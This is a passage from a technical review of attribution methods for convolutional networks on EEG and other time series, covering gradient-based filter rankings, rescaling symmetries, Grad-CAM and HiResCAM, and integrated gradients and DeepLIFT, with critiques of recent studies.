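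Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that removing one filter at a time resembles computing a gradient, so that test favours gradient times activation. In their other test, they trained small classifiers to distinguish five kinds of image from the outputs of a few selected filters, without removing any filters. With 20 filters, accuracy over four such tasks was 60% when they selected the filters by activation, 72.5% by averaged gradient and 84% by gradient times activation. This supports the same order, at least for image networks.

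Gradient times activation matches ablation exactly only if the score is linear in the filter's output. It can overshoot when the output must pass a threshold. If the score is max(a − 1, 0) and the output a is 1.1, setting a to zero lowers the score by 0.1, but the slope is 1, so the product is 1.1. The product can also be zero in a saturated network, where the score depends on the output but no longer changes when the output changes slightly.

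### Rescaling a filter without changing the predictions

If we multiply every weight of the beta filter by 100 and divide the weight on its output by 100, the score becomes z = 0.1·a_α + 0.04·a_β.

| | Alpha filter | Beta filter before | Beta filter after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response in the passband | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Activation | 10 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Contribution | 1 | 2 | 2 |

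The network still gives every input the same score as before, but the beta filter now has the larger activation and the smaller sensitivity, which reverses both rankings. Its contribution is still 2, because the factor of 100 in the activation cancels the factor of 1/100 in the derivative. A ranking by activation or sensitivity therefore depends partly on how the network divides a path's strength between the filter and the weights after it.

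*Path-conditioned training* (2026) gives the general form of this operation for ReLU networks, which multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a factor λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ. With a positive λ, the predictions stay the same because max(0, λa) equals λ·max(0, a). The ELU lacks this property, but the band-pass filters of Borra and colleagues reach the spatial filters through linear steps alone, so rescaling there preserves the predictions whatever nonlinearity comes later.

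Two linear layers in a row allow more than rescaling. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that one layer can mix its outputs in any reversible way if the next layer undoes the mixing. This mixing changes the contributions. If the alpha filter's weights become the sum of both filters' original weights, its output is 10.5, and the same score is 0.1·10.5 + 3.9·0.5, so the contributions are now 1.05 and 1.95 instead of 1 and 2.

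A sinc layer removes most of this freedom. Training adjusts only the cutoffs, so it cannot make a filter 100 times stronger or merge two separate bands into one filter. Mixing would also fail in the network of Borra and colleagues because each spatial filter receives only one band. Sensitivities in such a network have the same fixed unit as the recording.

For ordinary filters, the question is whether training settles on a particular scale. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and proved that a broad class of changes that preserve a network's function can affect its hidden signals only by adding signals or by duplicating or scaling existing ones. In one example, networks that computed exactly the same function had almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity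 between inputs.

Theiss and colleagues also found conditions under which choosing the network with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity. For a single path with filter weights of size u and output weight v, this works because rescaling changes the sum u² + v² but not the product u·v. If the product is 4, the sum is 17 for u = 1 and v = 4, but 8 for u = v = 2. A penalty on squared weights, which is common in training, therefore favours balanced paths.

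If u starts at 1 for both filters in the example, balancing them gives sensitivities of 0.32 for alpha and 2 for beta. Balancing makes the sensitivities less arbitrary because they now reflect the strength of the whole path from input to score. They still leave out how much signal passes along that path, so the sensitivities differ by about 6 to 1 while the contributions differ by 2 to 1.

### Batch normalization and quiet frequency bands

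Many networks rescale their signals deliberately. Batch normalization subtracts from each filter's output its mean μ_j, divides by its standard deviation σ_j, and then applies a learned scale and offset. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of examples. After training, the network usually uses stored values, so the step is linear:

Ŷ_j = (Y_j − μ_j)/σ_j, and therefore ∂z_k/∂Y_j = (1/σ_j) · ∂z_k/∂Ŷ_j.

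Suppose an alpha filter's output has a standard deviation of 5 and a high-gamma filter's output has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the score has a derivative of 0.2 with respect to each normalized signal, the derivatives before normalization are 0.04 for alpha and 0.4 for high gamma. These sensitivities differ by a factor of ten, although the later layers respond equally to the two normalized signals. Each derivative correctly gives the effect of a one-unit change, but one unit is two standard deviations of the high-gamma signal and only a fifth of a standard deviation of the alpha signal.

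Borra and colleagues placed a normalization directly after the band-pass filters, and they compute sensitivity as the derivative with respect to the filters' output before that normalization. The network normalizes again after the spatial filters. The steps between the two normalizations are linear, so the second largely cancels the scale set by the first. This leaves the derivative scaled by one over the standard deviation of the spatially combined signal, in the units of the recording, so low-amplitude bands still get larger derivatives.

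This could inflate high frequencies in a band ranking, because EEG power generally falls as frequency rises. Borra and colleagues standardized each electrode's signal beforehand, but that sets only its overall size and leaves the balance between frequencies roughly unchanged. If power fell with the square of frequency, the output of a filter at 80 Hz would have one eighth the standard deviation of that of an equally wide filter at 10 Hz. Its sensitivity would then be eight times as large for the same influence per standard deviation. Narrow filters would likewise have higher sensitivity than wide ones for the same influence, because they pass less power.

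The effect may have helped high gamma reach the top of the 2020 ranking for executed movements. Alpha's high rank for imagined hand movements is more reliable because the effect would work against it. This inference from the chain rule does not establish how large the effect was in the trained networks. When Borra and colleagues trained the network without normalization, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points for executed movements and 14.8 for imagined ones.

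Multiplying each filter's sensitivity by σ_j would directly check whether the order of the bands changes. The product is the change in the score per standard deviation of the filter's output. Rescaling a filter does not change this product, and unlike the contribution, it can be large in a trial where the filter's output is small.

### Adding the same function to every class score

Even a contribution can be misleading if the class score is ambiguous. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that one can add any function g of the input to all the class scores without changing the softmax probabilities, because these depend only on differences between scores. The training loss and its gradient stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

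Suppose a network has two classes, left hand and right hand, with scores z_L = a_α and z_R = −a_α. The probability of the left hand is 1/(1 + exp(−2a_α)), which does not depend on the beta filter. Adding 5·a_β to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the left-hand score then has a sensitivity of 5 to the beta filter and only 1 to the alpha filter.

Gradient times activation has the same problem. If the beta output is 2, its contribution to the left-hand score is 10. Removing the filter lowers both the left-hand and right-hand scores by 10, so the prediction stays the same. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that tests which delete parts of an input measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a score.

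Ordinary training does little to control such a shared component. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that the gradient of the usual classification error with respect to the score of class c is P_c − t_c, where P_c is the predicted probability of class c and t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the targets each sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero across the classes.

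Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the classes' weights in the last layer, so the random average they started with stays in every score and every sensitivity. Borra and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the average in their network could drift without increasing the classification error.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an experiment in which VGG19, a standard image classifier, was altered so that all its scores shifted together. Heatmaps based on the scores became strongly distorted, while those based on the probabilities stayed the same. Because the alteration was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show how large such shifts are after normal training.

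Score gradients can be arbitrary, yet they often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a class score also acts as a rough measure of how typical an input is of its class. Gradients became more informative when they trained image networks to match the actual distribution of the images more closely, and less informative when they trained them to match it less closely. On this view, the gradient of the left-hand score would point to whatever is typical of left-hand trials, including features that all imagined movements share.

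The remedy is to differentiate a quantity that does not change when the same amount is added to every score. The difference z_L − z_R has a derivative of 2 with respect to the alpha output and 0 with respect to the beta output, both before and after the addition of 5·a_β. With more than two classes, one option is the logarithm of the class probability. Its derivative is the target score's derivative minus the probability-weighted average of all the scores' derivatives, which is the bracket in the earlier formula for ∂P_k/∂Y_j. For the correct class, this is the negative of the gradient of the classification error. Lerma and Lucas, who generally prefer probabilities to scores, therefore suggest log-probabilities as an alternative to probabilities. In their preliminary tests, probabilities and log-probabilities usually gave similar image heatmaps. The gradient of a log-probability still shrinks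 when the prediction is confident. With two classes, the derivative of log P_L is (1 − P_L) times that of z_L − z_R, so at P_L = 0.99 it is only 1% as large. Lerma and Lucas accept that methods prone to vanishing gradients may work better with scores.

The log-odds, log(P_k/(1 − P_k)), avoid both difficulties. Their derivative is

∂z_k/∂Y_j − Σ_(m≠k) [P_m/(1 − P_k)] · ∂z_m/∂Y_j.

The weights in the sum add up to 1, so any function shared by all the class scores cancels, and the result does not shrink merely because P_k approaches 1. The log-odds are the difference between the two scores when there are two classes, and with four classes they mainly compare the target class with the highest-scoring other class.

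*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a related result for Grad-CAM, a method that turns gradients and filter outputs into heatmaps. The heatmap for the target class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's score heatmap and the other classes' score heatmaps. Subtracting them removes regions that support several classes at once.

Experiments do not consistently favour either probabilities or scores. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses image networks with a planted trigger, so that the correct explanation is known. Grad-CAM-type methods tended to do better with probabilities, methods that add up gradients over a series of inputs tended to do better with scores, and results for plain gradient methods fluctuated. The benchmark did not test differences of scores, so it is more informative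 about the choice between probabilities and scores than about using differences as a remedy.

### Reading importance from filters and weights

Some researchers infer importance from the trained filters instead of from gradients. *Retrieving Filter Spectra in CNN for Explainable Sleep Stage Classification* (Goerttler, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the magnitude spectra of all the filters in a network's first layer and compares the result with the frequencies that distinguish the sleep stages in the data. It measures how well each frequency distinguishes the stages by dividing the variation between the stages' average spectra by the variation within stages.

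Goerttler and colleagues tested two networks, EEGNet and their own MSA-CNN, on two sleep datasets with recordings from 10 and 20 people. Below 12 Hz, the filter spectra resembled the differences between sleep stages. In the dataset where the stages differed most in the alpha range, the filter spectra also peaked there. In the other dataset, both the filter spectra and the stage differences were flat in that range. Above 12 Hz, the filter spectra no longer matched the stage differences but were similar across the two datasets. They suggest that filters at these frequencies capture the shape of EEG waves.

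The method takes little computation and works for filters without a single passband. Unlike a gradient ranking, it also compares the network with a measurement made independently of it. The match at low frequencies is evidence that training adapted the filters to the data. But this evidence rests on few points, because EEGNet's spectrum is spaced at 2 Hz and has only six values between 0.5 and 12 Hz. Goerttler and colleagues call their correlation estimates potentially unreliable.

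The average spectrum also includes filters that the later layers do not use. Because EEGNet normalizes each filter's output, multiplying one filter's weights by 100 would make that filter dominate the average but barely change the predictions. The spectrum describes what the first layer extracts, so a frequency that is prominent in it may have little effect on the class scores.

A more ambitious alternative is a network whose weights researchers can read directly. *Unveiling multi-domain signatures of EEG oscillations using a fully-interpretable convolutional neural network* (Borra and Magosso, 2025) describes one with 32 band-pass filters, two spatial filters for each, and a final layer with one weight per signal, time window and class. By Borra and Magosso's count, 97.5% of its trainable parameters directly represent a frequency, an electrode weight or a time weight. They argue that this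 design avoids the choices required by a separate explanation method.

Borra and Magosso measured the importance of a frequency by counting how many filters pass it, and the importance of electrodes and time windows by averaging the absolute weights. They trained separate networks for 72 people from three motor-imagery datasets. In all three datasets, the filters most often covered frequencies around 12 Hz, and the electrodes with the largest weights were over the motor areas.

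Training moved the filters toward the alpha band (8 to 13 Hz). Their centre frequencies started at random between 4 and 40 Hz, so about 14% would have been in that band before training. In the trained network that Borra and Magosso show as an example, almost half were. The time weights also agree with a conventional analysis of the same recordings. They peaked early in the two datasets where the cue soon disappeared, and stayed high in the one where it remained on the screen.

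The version with sinc filters was significantly more accurate in 18 of 24 comparisons with six conventional networks, and the other six differences were not significant. Borra and Magosso have so far tested the approach only on motor imagery.

Readable weights do not necessarily measure importance. When Borra and Magosso count passbands, a filter counts fully even if the final layer gives it weights near zero. Electrode weights can also mislead when compared between bands. Because a normalization follows the spatial filters, multiplying all of one band's electrode weights by 10 would make the band look ten times as important but would barely affect the predictions. This rescaling does not affect comparisons between electrodes within one spatial filter.

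The same architecture allows a better measure, because each signal still belongs to a single band when it reaches the final layer, and that layer is linear. If p_j[m] is the pooled value of signal j in time window m, the signal's contribution to the decision between left and right hand is

C_j = Σ_m (w_L[j,m] − w_R[j,m]) · (p_j[m] − the average of p_j[m] over all trials).

The contributions of all 64 signals add up exactly to z_L − z_R minus its average over the trials. Any function added to both scores cancels in the difference, and multiplying a filter's weights by a constant has almost no effect because of the normalization. A drop in mu power counts as evidence. The formula works just as well for the 2020 network, which has the same kind of final layer.

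## Gradients as weights on filter outputs in Grad-CAM

A filter's contribution is the sum over time of its gradients times its activations. Summing the same products over all filters at each time step instead gives a map of when the evidence for a class appears. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a popular way to draw such maps, but it averages each filter's gradient over time before multiplying. This averaging changes nothing in some networks, but in others it can hide the evidence or place it at the wrong time.

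### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM extends an older method for image networks, class activation mapping (CAM), which needs no gradients. Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, applied CAM to time series. Their network has three convolutional layers, the last with 128 filters. It averages each of the 128 output signals over the whole series, a step called global average pooling, and a final linear layer multiplies each average by one weight per class. If a_j[t] is the activation of filter j at time t, T is the number of time steps and w_k[j] is the filter's weight for class k, the score is

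z_k = Σ_j w_k[j] · (1/T) · Σ_t a_j[t],

apart from a constant offset. Swapping the two sums gives

z_k = (1/T) · Σ_t M_k[t], with M_k[t] = Σ_j w_k[j]·a_j[t].

The series M_k is the class activation map, and its average over time equals the score. Suppose filter A outputs 0, 3, 1, 0 and has a weight of 2, and filter B outputs 2, 0, 0, 2 and has a weight of −1.

| Weight × activation | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | Average |
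|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Filter B | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Map (sum of both) | −2 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1. The last column contains the contributions of the two filters, and the bottom row shows how the same score is spread over time.

Wang, Yan and Oates drew maps for CBF, a standard collection of artificial series with three shapes. The maps highlighted a sharp drop for one class, a sharp rise followed by a slow decline for another, and a long plateau for the third. They judged these examples by eye, but the link between map and score needs no experiment in this architecture, because the network computes the score by summing the map's values. The maps locate the evidence less exactly, because the three layers have filters of 8, 5 and 3 weights, so each map value depends on 14 consecutive measurements.

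### Average gradients in place of weights

CAM requires global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by replacing the final layer's weights with gradients. For signals in time, their formulas become

α_k[j] = (1/T) · Σ_t ∂z_k/∂a_j[t] and L_k[t] = max(0, Σ_j α_k[j]·a_j[t]).

The first formula averages the gradient over time, which gives one weight per filter. The second multiplies each filter's activations by its weight, sums the results across filters and sets negative values to zero. Unlike the sensitivity that Borra and colleagues used to rank filters, the average keeps the sign of the gradient, so a filter can be evidence against a class.

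With global average pooling, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, except that it divides the values by T and discards the negative ones. Each activation affects the score only through its filter's average, so ∂z_k/∂a_j[t] = w_k[j]/T at every time step. Averaging over time therefore gives α_k[j] = w_k[j]/T, and the weighted sum over filters is M_k[t]/T. Researchers usually rescale a map so that its largest value is 1, which removes the factor 1/T.

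Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because in photographs these tend to mark objects of other classes. Keeping them raised the error rate in locating objects from 60% to 75%.

Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, so users have to choose one. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last, whose filters respond to the most class-specific patterns while still preserving position, and they found that earlier layers of image networks gave worse maps. The choice is less settled for time series. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, studied a network that predicts how long an aircraft engine will keep working, and on their measures the layer usually chosen for images was not the best. *Gaussian Connectivity-Driven EEG Imaging for Deep Learning-Based Motor Imagery Classification* (2025) applied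 Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, to all three convolutional layers of one design. The first layer's maps were spread broadly over the electrodes and the third layer's covered only a few, so a finding about which electrodes matter can depend on the layer.

### Gradients that cancel

Suppose one filter's output measures mu power, which falls from 3 before an imagined movement to 1 during it. The score responds to the drop:

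z = a[1] − a[2] = 3 − 1 = 2.

The gradients are 1 and −1. Their average is 0, so the Grad-CAM map is zero everywhere, although this filter supplies the entire score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 3 and −1, which add up to 2.

A network with global average pooling can't compute this difference from one filter's output, because it weights all time steps equally. The last layer of Borra and colleagues' network has a separate weight for each of 15 time windows, so it can compute the difference, but Grad-CAM would average those weights and lose the distinction between windows.

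Averaging the gradients over time can also make the map peak at the wrong time step. Suppose a filter's activations are a[1] = 1 and a[2] = 5, and the score is z = 2·a[1]. The gradients are 2 and 0, so their average is 1 and the map is 1 and 5. It peaks at the second time step, which has no effect on the score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give 2 and 0 instead. In general, Grad-CAM multiplies all of a filter's activations by the same number, which may be negative, so the filter's contribution to the map doesn't reflect how its gradients vary over time.

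Band-pass filters make the problem worse because their outputs oscillate. In the earlier example, where the output is 1, −1, 1, −1 and the derivatives alternate between 0.02 and −0.02, the map is empty even though a stronger oscillation raises the score. If all four derivatives are 0.02 instead, the map is 0.02, 0, 0.02, 0, although the strength of the oscillation has no effect on the score. Grad-CAM is therefore poorly suited to the outputs of a first layer of band-pass filters. It makes more sense after a nonlinearity and pooling have turned each oscillation into a measure of its strength.

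### Multiplying at each time step

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. Their map is

H_k[t] = Σ_j a_j[t] · ∂z_k/∂a_j[t],

which is gradient times activation, summed over filters instead of over time. They prove that this map is exact if the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single linear layer. The gradients are then the weights of that layer, and the products are the terms that the network adds up to obtain the score. The map's values sum to the score minus the constant offset. With global average pooling, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM all give the same map up to a constant, before any negative values are removed.

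The proof does not extend to earlier layers or to networks that end in several fully connected layers, because the gradient is then only a local slope. It applies to positions in the last convolutional layer, and each position depends on a longer stretch of the input. Like other measures based on a single class score, the map includes anything the network adds equally to all class scores.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs, using two networks that meet the condition. They report an error of zero for HiResCAM in every object class and a positive error for Grad-CAM. The zeros follow from the proof and aren't independent evidence, because the comparison uses the HiResCAM map as the correct answer. The positive errors show that the averaging changes maps in trained networks as well as in constructed examples. When 42 paid raters compared pairs of maps, they more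 often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger in 16 of 20 object classes. In chest scans with lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

Lee, Lee and Yu (2021), in *Learnable Dynamic Temporal Pooling for Time Series Classification*, arrived at the same formula for time series. They argue that global pooling discards useful information because a pattern's meaning can depend on when it occurs in the series. Their network divides the last layer's output into consecutive segments by matching it to a learned sequence of typical segments, then pools each segment separately and gives each its own class weights. CAM cannot handle weights that change between segments, so Lee et al. multiply every activation by its own gradient. If the network pools by summing the values in each segment, the map at time t equals the activations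 at t times the weights of the segment that contains t.

This sum is exact only while the segment borders stay fixed. Deleting a highlighted stretch of the series could cause the matching step to move the borders, and the score could then change by more or less than the map indicates.

Solís-Martín and colleagues chose a compromise for their engine data, which consist of 20 series of 160 time steps. They keep the overall average but add two partial averages to each filter's weight, one over time for each series and one over the series for each time step. The weights can then differ between series and over time, but the user must decide how much each partial average counts.

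### What the map leaves out

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both add up the weighted outputs of all filters at each time step, so neither shows which filter produced a given value in the map. In the table above, filter B alone produced the two negative values, but this can't be seen from the map. If filter A's output at the first time step were 1 instead of 0, the products would be 2 and −2, and the map would be zero there even though both filters affect the score.

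The separate rows are easy to keep. In Borra and colleagues' network, computing the products just after the ELU and summing them within each frequency band would give an exact time-frequency map for each trial.

Setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against a class. In the table, the map becomes 0, 6, 2, 0, which averages 2 although the score is 1. To show the evidence against the class, Selvaraju and colleagues offer a second map, which reverses the sign of all gradients before discarding negative values. It highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. A single plot of the signed map would convey the same information as the two maps.

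A signed map, like a contribution, still misses evidence that consists of a weak signal, such as a drop in mu power, unless the researcher first subtracts the average activation over all trials. Without this step, the map is nearly blank when the evidence for the left hand is strongest.

Grad-CAM maps lose time resolution in two ways. Each pooling step shortens the signals, so a map from a deep layer has fewer values than the input has samples. Users interpolate the map to the input's length, which produces a smooth curve but adds no information. Each value also depends on all the input samples that earlier filters combined to produce it, and interpolation doesn't show how wide that range of samples is.

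### Separate maps for variables and time in XCM

Many recordings have several variables, such as electrodes or motion sensors, and a map over time alone doesn't show which variable mattered. *XCM* (Fauvel, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced a network with two parallel paths to show this. Filters in the first path slide along each variable separately, so for D variables and T time steps, each filter outputs a T × D grid. Filters in the second path cover all the variables at once, and each outputs a single series of T values. The network then reduces each path to one signal per column, joins the results into a T × (D + 1) grid, and applies another convolution, global average pooling and the final layer.

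Fauvel and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the first convolution in each path. For the first path they average a filter's gradient over time and variables, and for the second over time:

w_k[j] = (1/(T·D)) · Σ_t Σ_d ∂z_k/∂A_j[t,d] and q_k[j] = (1/T) · Σ_t ∂z_k/∂B_j[t],

where A_j and B_j are the outputs of filter j in the two paths. Weighting the outputs, adding them up and discarding negative values gives a map of T × D values that separates the variables and a map of T values for time.

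XCM pads the series with extra values at both ends so that convolution doesn't shorten it, and the maps need no interpolation along the time axis. A test of the design used 20 series of 100 time steps, each with two sine-wave variables. In half of them, the first variable contained a square wave from step 60 to step 80. After training on ten series, XCM classified the other ten correctly. In the example shown, high values in the time map ran from step 63 to step 76. The overlap with the true interval, measured as the shared length divided by the combined length, was 0.65. MTEX-CNN, an earlier network that shortens its signals, scored 0.40.

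The comparison supports using padding, but a map's overlap with the square wave does not measure how well the map matches the network's computation. XCM could have recognized the square wave from only part of it, and a correct map would then cover only that part. For this reason, Draelos and Carin reject overlap scores as a test of explanations.

Fauvel and colleagues describe their two maps as faithful, but both come from early layers. XCM ends in global average pooling, but nonlinear layers lie between these maps and the pooling, so the equivalence with CAM doesn't apply. Averaging the gradients over variables can also make them cancel, for instance when a filter's output raises the score at one electrode and lowers it at another.

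Padding also leaves the width of the filters unchanged. In the sine-wave test, each filter covered 20 time steps, the same length as the interval it was meant to find. Fauvel and colleagues measured accuracy on 30 public datasets and chose the filter length for each by cross-validation. For 15 of the datasets, the chosen length was at least 80% of the series. A time map from a network with filters that long has a value for every time step, but most of those values depend on more than half of the series.

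The maps can be useful even if their timing is imprecise. In *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations*, Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025) took three datasets with 8 to 11 classes each, merged each dataset's classes into two, and trained XCM to tell the two apart. They then grouped the series by similarity to recover the original classes. Adding the saliency maps to the signals gave better groups than using the signals alone. The maps therefore contained information about how the network treated different kinds of series, but the test did not measure whether they highlighted the right moments.

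### Recent uses on EEG

In *Deep Learning-Based Decoding and Feature Visualization of Motor Imagery Speeds*, Todoroki, Phunruangsakao and colleagues (2025) asked 13 people to imagine grasping at one of three speeds or to rest. Their network, EEGConformer, has a convolutional part followed by self-attention, which lets distant time points influence each other. It classified 62% of the trials correctly, against a chance level of 29%. They applied Grad-CAM to the output of the convolutional part, kept the negative values and averaged the map in half-second steps. The values were high in the second before the imagined movement and lower during it, which they interpret as reflecting movement planning.

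During that second, the screen also showed which task to perform. As in the recordings that Trocellier and colleagues studied, the network may have used the response to this cue, in which case the map reflects seeing the instruction instead of planning the movement. The sign of a value in the map shows whether the activations raise or lower the class score, but Todoroki and colleagues read positive values as a rise in the brain rhythm and negative values as a drop. A drop in the rhythm can either raise or lower the score. They did not check the map by altering the recordings, and they warn that its resolution may be too low for fine detail.

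They multiplied the EEG by the Grad-CAM map over time to obtain scalp maps. This multiplies every electrode's signal by the same series, so differences between electrodes come from the EEG and not from the network's electrode weights. *Eye-Movement-Assisted Time–Frequency EEG Decoding for Multimodal Robotic Arm Control* (2026) also multiplies the EEG by a Grad-CAM map and reports that the result is concentrated over the motor cortex. The original signals were mostly concentrated there too, so this is weak evidence about what the network had learned.

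In *Interpretable EEG Emotion Classification via CNN Model and Gradient-Weighted Class Activation Mapping*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied Grad-CAM to a network that classifies emotions from EEG recordings of 32 people watching music videos. Each input is one second of EEG, arranged as a grid of 128 time samples by 32 electrodes. They computed the Grad-CAM map at the last of six convolutional layers, stretched it to the size of the input and averaged it over time and 14,000 samples per class. In the task with four emotional states, thirteen electrodes stood out, mainly over the right frontal and left parietal areas. They consider this consistent with theories about how the two halves of the brain process emotion.

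The architecture casts doubt on this result. Each filter covers five neighbouring rows of the electrode grid, so after six layers a value in the map can depend on 25 of the 32 electrodes. Neighbouring rows therefore tend to receive similar values. In the dataset's electrode order, the 13 selected electrodes form two unbroken runs, rows 9 to 15 and rows 20 to 25, as expected from a map that varies smoothly across rows. Reordering the electrodes, retraining the network and repeating the analysis would show whether the same electrodes stand out.

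Zhao, Cao and colleagues checked whether the result was stable by repeating the averaging with subsets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples. In the four-state task, the electrode scores correlated with the full result at 0.94 or more. This rules out a chance result from too few samples, but not a systematic error in the maps, which would appear in every subset because they all used the same method.

Grad-CAM can be linked to frequency bands more directly when the network's input is a spectrogram, an image of signal strength by time and frequency, because the Grad-CAM map then has a frequency axis too. *Neural network architectures and normalization techniques for automated sleep stage classification* (Choi, Oh and Ahn, 2026) used this input for one of several networks that classified sleep in mice. In the later layers, the map highlighted theta for REM sleep, low frequencies for non-REM sleep and high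 frequencies for wakefulness, all of which match known physiology. But the input image also contains the strength of the muscle signal, in rows next to the highest EEG frequencies. Muscles are most active during wakefulness, and convolution mixes neighbouring rows, so the highlighted high frequencies may partly reflect muscle activity.

Other sleep studies compare the maps with events in the recording. *MFSleepNet* (2026) places its maps beside marked sleep spindles, slow waves and eye movements, and reports that they generally coincide. This is a better check than judging a map by its general appearance, but some agreement would occur even with poorly chosen weights, because large waves tend to produce large activations and Grad-CAM maps follow the shape of the activations. A map of the same recording for a different sleep stage would help separate the effect of the weights from that of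 the activations, since only the weights would change.

*SleepStageNet* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of a slow and a fast branch. It finds broad highlights in several slow-branch examples and narrower ones in some fast-branch examples, but calls these maps qualitative because nobody had marked the events independently. The paper also sets one channel at a time to zero and measures the drop in Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct sleep stages and 0 for chance agreement. Zeroing the EEG channel C4 lowered kappa by 0.096, and zeroing C3 lowered it by 0.034. This measures how much the network relies on each channel, but does not test whether it relies on the highlighted times. Testing that would require zeroing a highlighted stretch of the recording and comparing the drop in kappa with the drop from zeroing an equally long stretch elsewhere.

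## Saturated networks and measures based on larger changes

Sensitivity, gradient times activation and Grad-CAM all use the derivative at the recorded signal, which describes only small changes. The derivative can be zero even though the score depends on the signal. This happens when the score has levelled off, so that a slightly stronger or weaker signal makes no difference, a state known as saturation. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate it with a network that adds two inputs and caps the result at 1. If the inputs are the activations of two filters, neither of them negative, the score is

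z = min(1, a1 + a2).

Suppose both activations are 1, so the score is min(1, 1 + 1) = 1. A small change in either activation leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times activation. Removing either filter alone also leaves the score at 1, because min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Rankings by sensitivity, by contribution or by single ablations would all put these two filters last, tied with filters that have no effect on the score.

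### Adding up gradients along a path

One remedy is to follow the score over the whole range from "no signal" to the recorded signal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) do this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a method called integrated gradients. The user chooses a baseline, which stands for the absence of a signal, and averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. They defined the method for inputs, but it works at any layer. If Y contains the outputs of all the filters and Y⁰ their baseline values, the contribution of filter j to the score of class k is

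C_jk = Σ_e Σ_t (Y_j[e,t] − Y_j⁰[e,t]) · ∫₀¹ ∂z_k/∂Y_j[e,t] dα,

with the derivative taken at the point Y⁰ + α(Y − Y⁰). Software replaces the integral by an average over 20 to 300 points on the line.

In the example with a baseline of zero, both activations equal α, so their sum is 2α. The gradient with respect to each activation is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5 and each filter contributes 0.5. As *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains, the plain gradient uses only the end of this line. The score is flat there, so the plain gradient is 0.

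*Time series saliency maps* (2025) points out that integrated gradients measure importance in the same domain as the input, so a map of a raw recording has one value per measurement and none per frequency. Applying the method to the outputs of band-pass filters gives a value for each band.

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed a related measure for hidden layers, called conductance. The user sets a baseline only for the network's input. As the input moves from the baseline to the recording, each hidden activation y changes too, and its conductance is

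∫₀¹ (∂z/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα.

This is the part of the change in the score that passes through y. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that it equals integrated gradients computed at the hidden layer, along whatever path the activations take. For a first layer of band-pass filters, the two measures are the same because the filters are linear, so a straight line in the input produces a straight line in their outputs. In deeper layers the path usually bends, so the two measures can differ.

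### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, needs no integral. It runs the network twice, on the recording and on a reference input, and compares every activation with its reference value. It then works backwards like backpropagation but replaces the slope of each nonlinearity f with a ratio of finite changes,

(f(u) − f(u⁰)) / (u − u⁰),

where u is the value entering the nonlinearity and u⁰ its reference value. They call this the rescale rule. The product of the ratios and weights along a path, times the signal's difference from its reference, is the signal's contribution.

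A network can compute the capped sum as h = max(0, 1 − a1 − a2) followed by z = 1 − h. With a reference of zero, the value entering the maximum goes from 1 to −1 and h goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the output change to the input change is 0.5, although the slope at −1 is 0. The two linear steps each multiply by −1, so each filter again contributes 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. For example, max(0, a1 − 1 − a2) and max(0, max(0, a1 − 1) − a2) are equal for non-negative activations a1 and a2. If a1 is 3, a2 is 1 and the reference is zero, both give a score of 1. The rescale rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the two activations in the first version, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients assign 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

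Layer-wise relevance propagation is older than both methods. It starts with the score as the "relevance" of the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each signal adds to the next layer's weighted sums:

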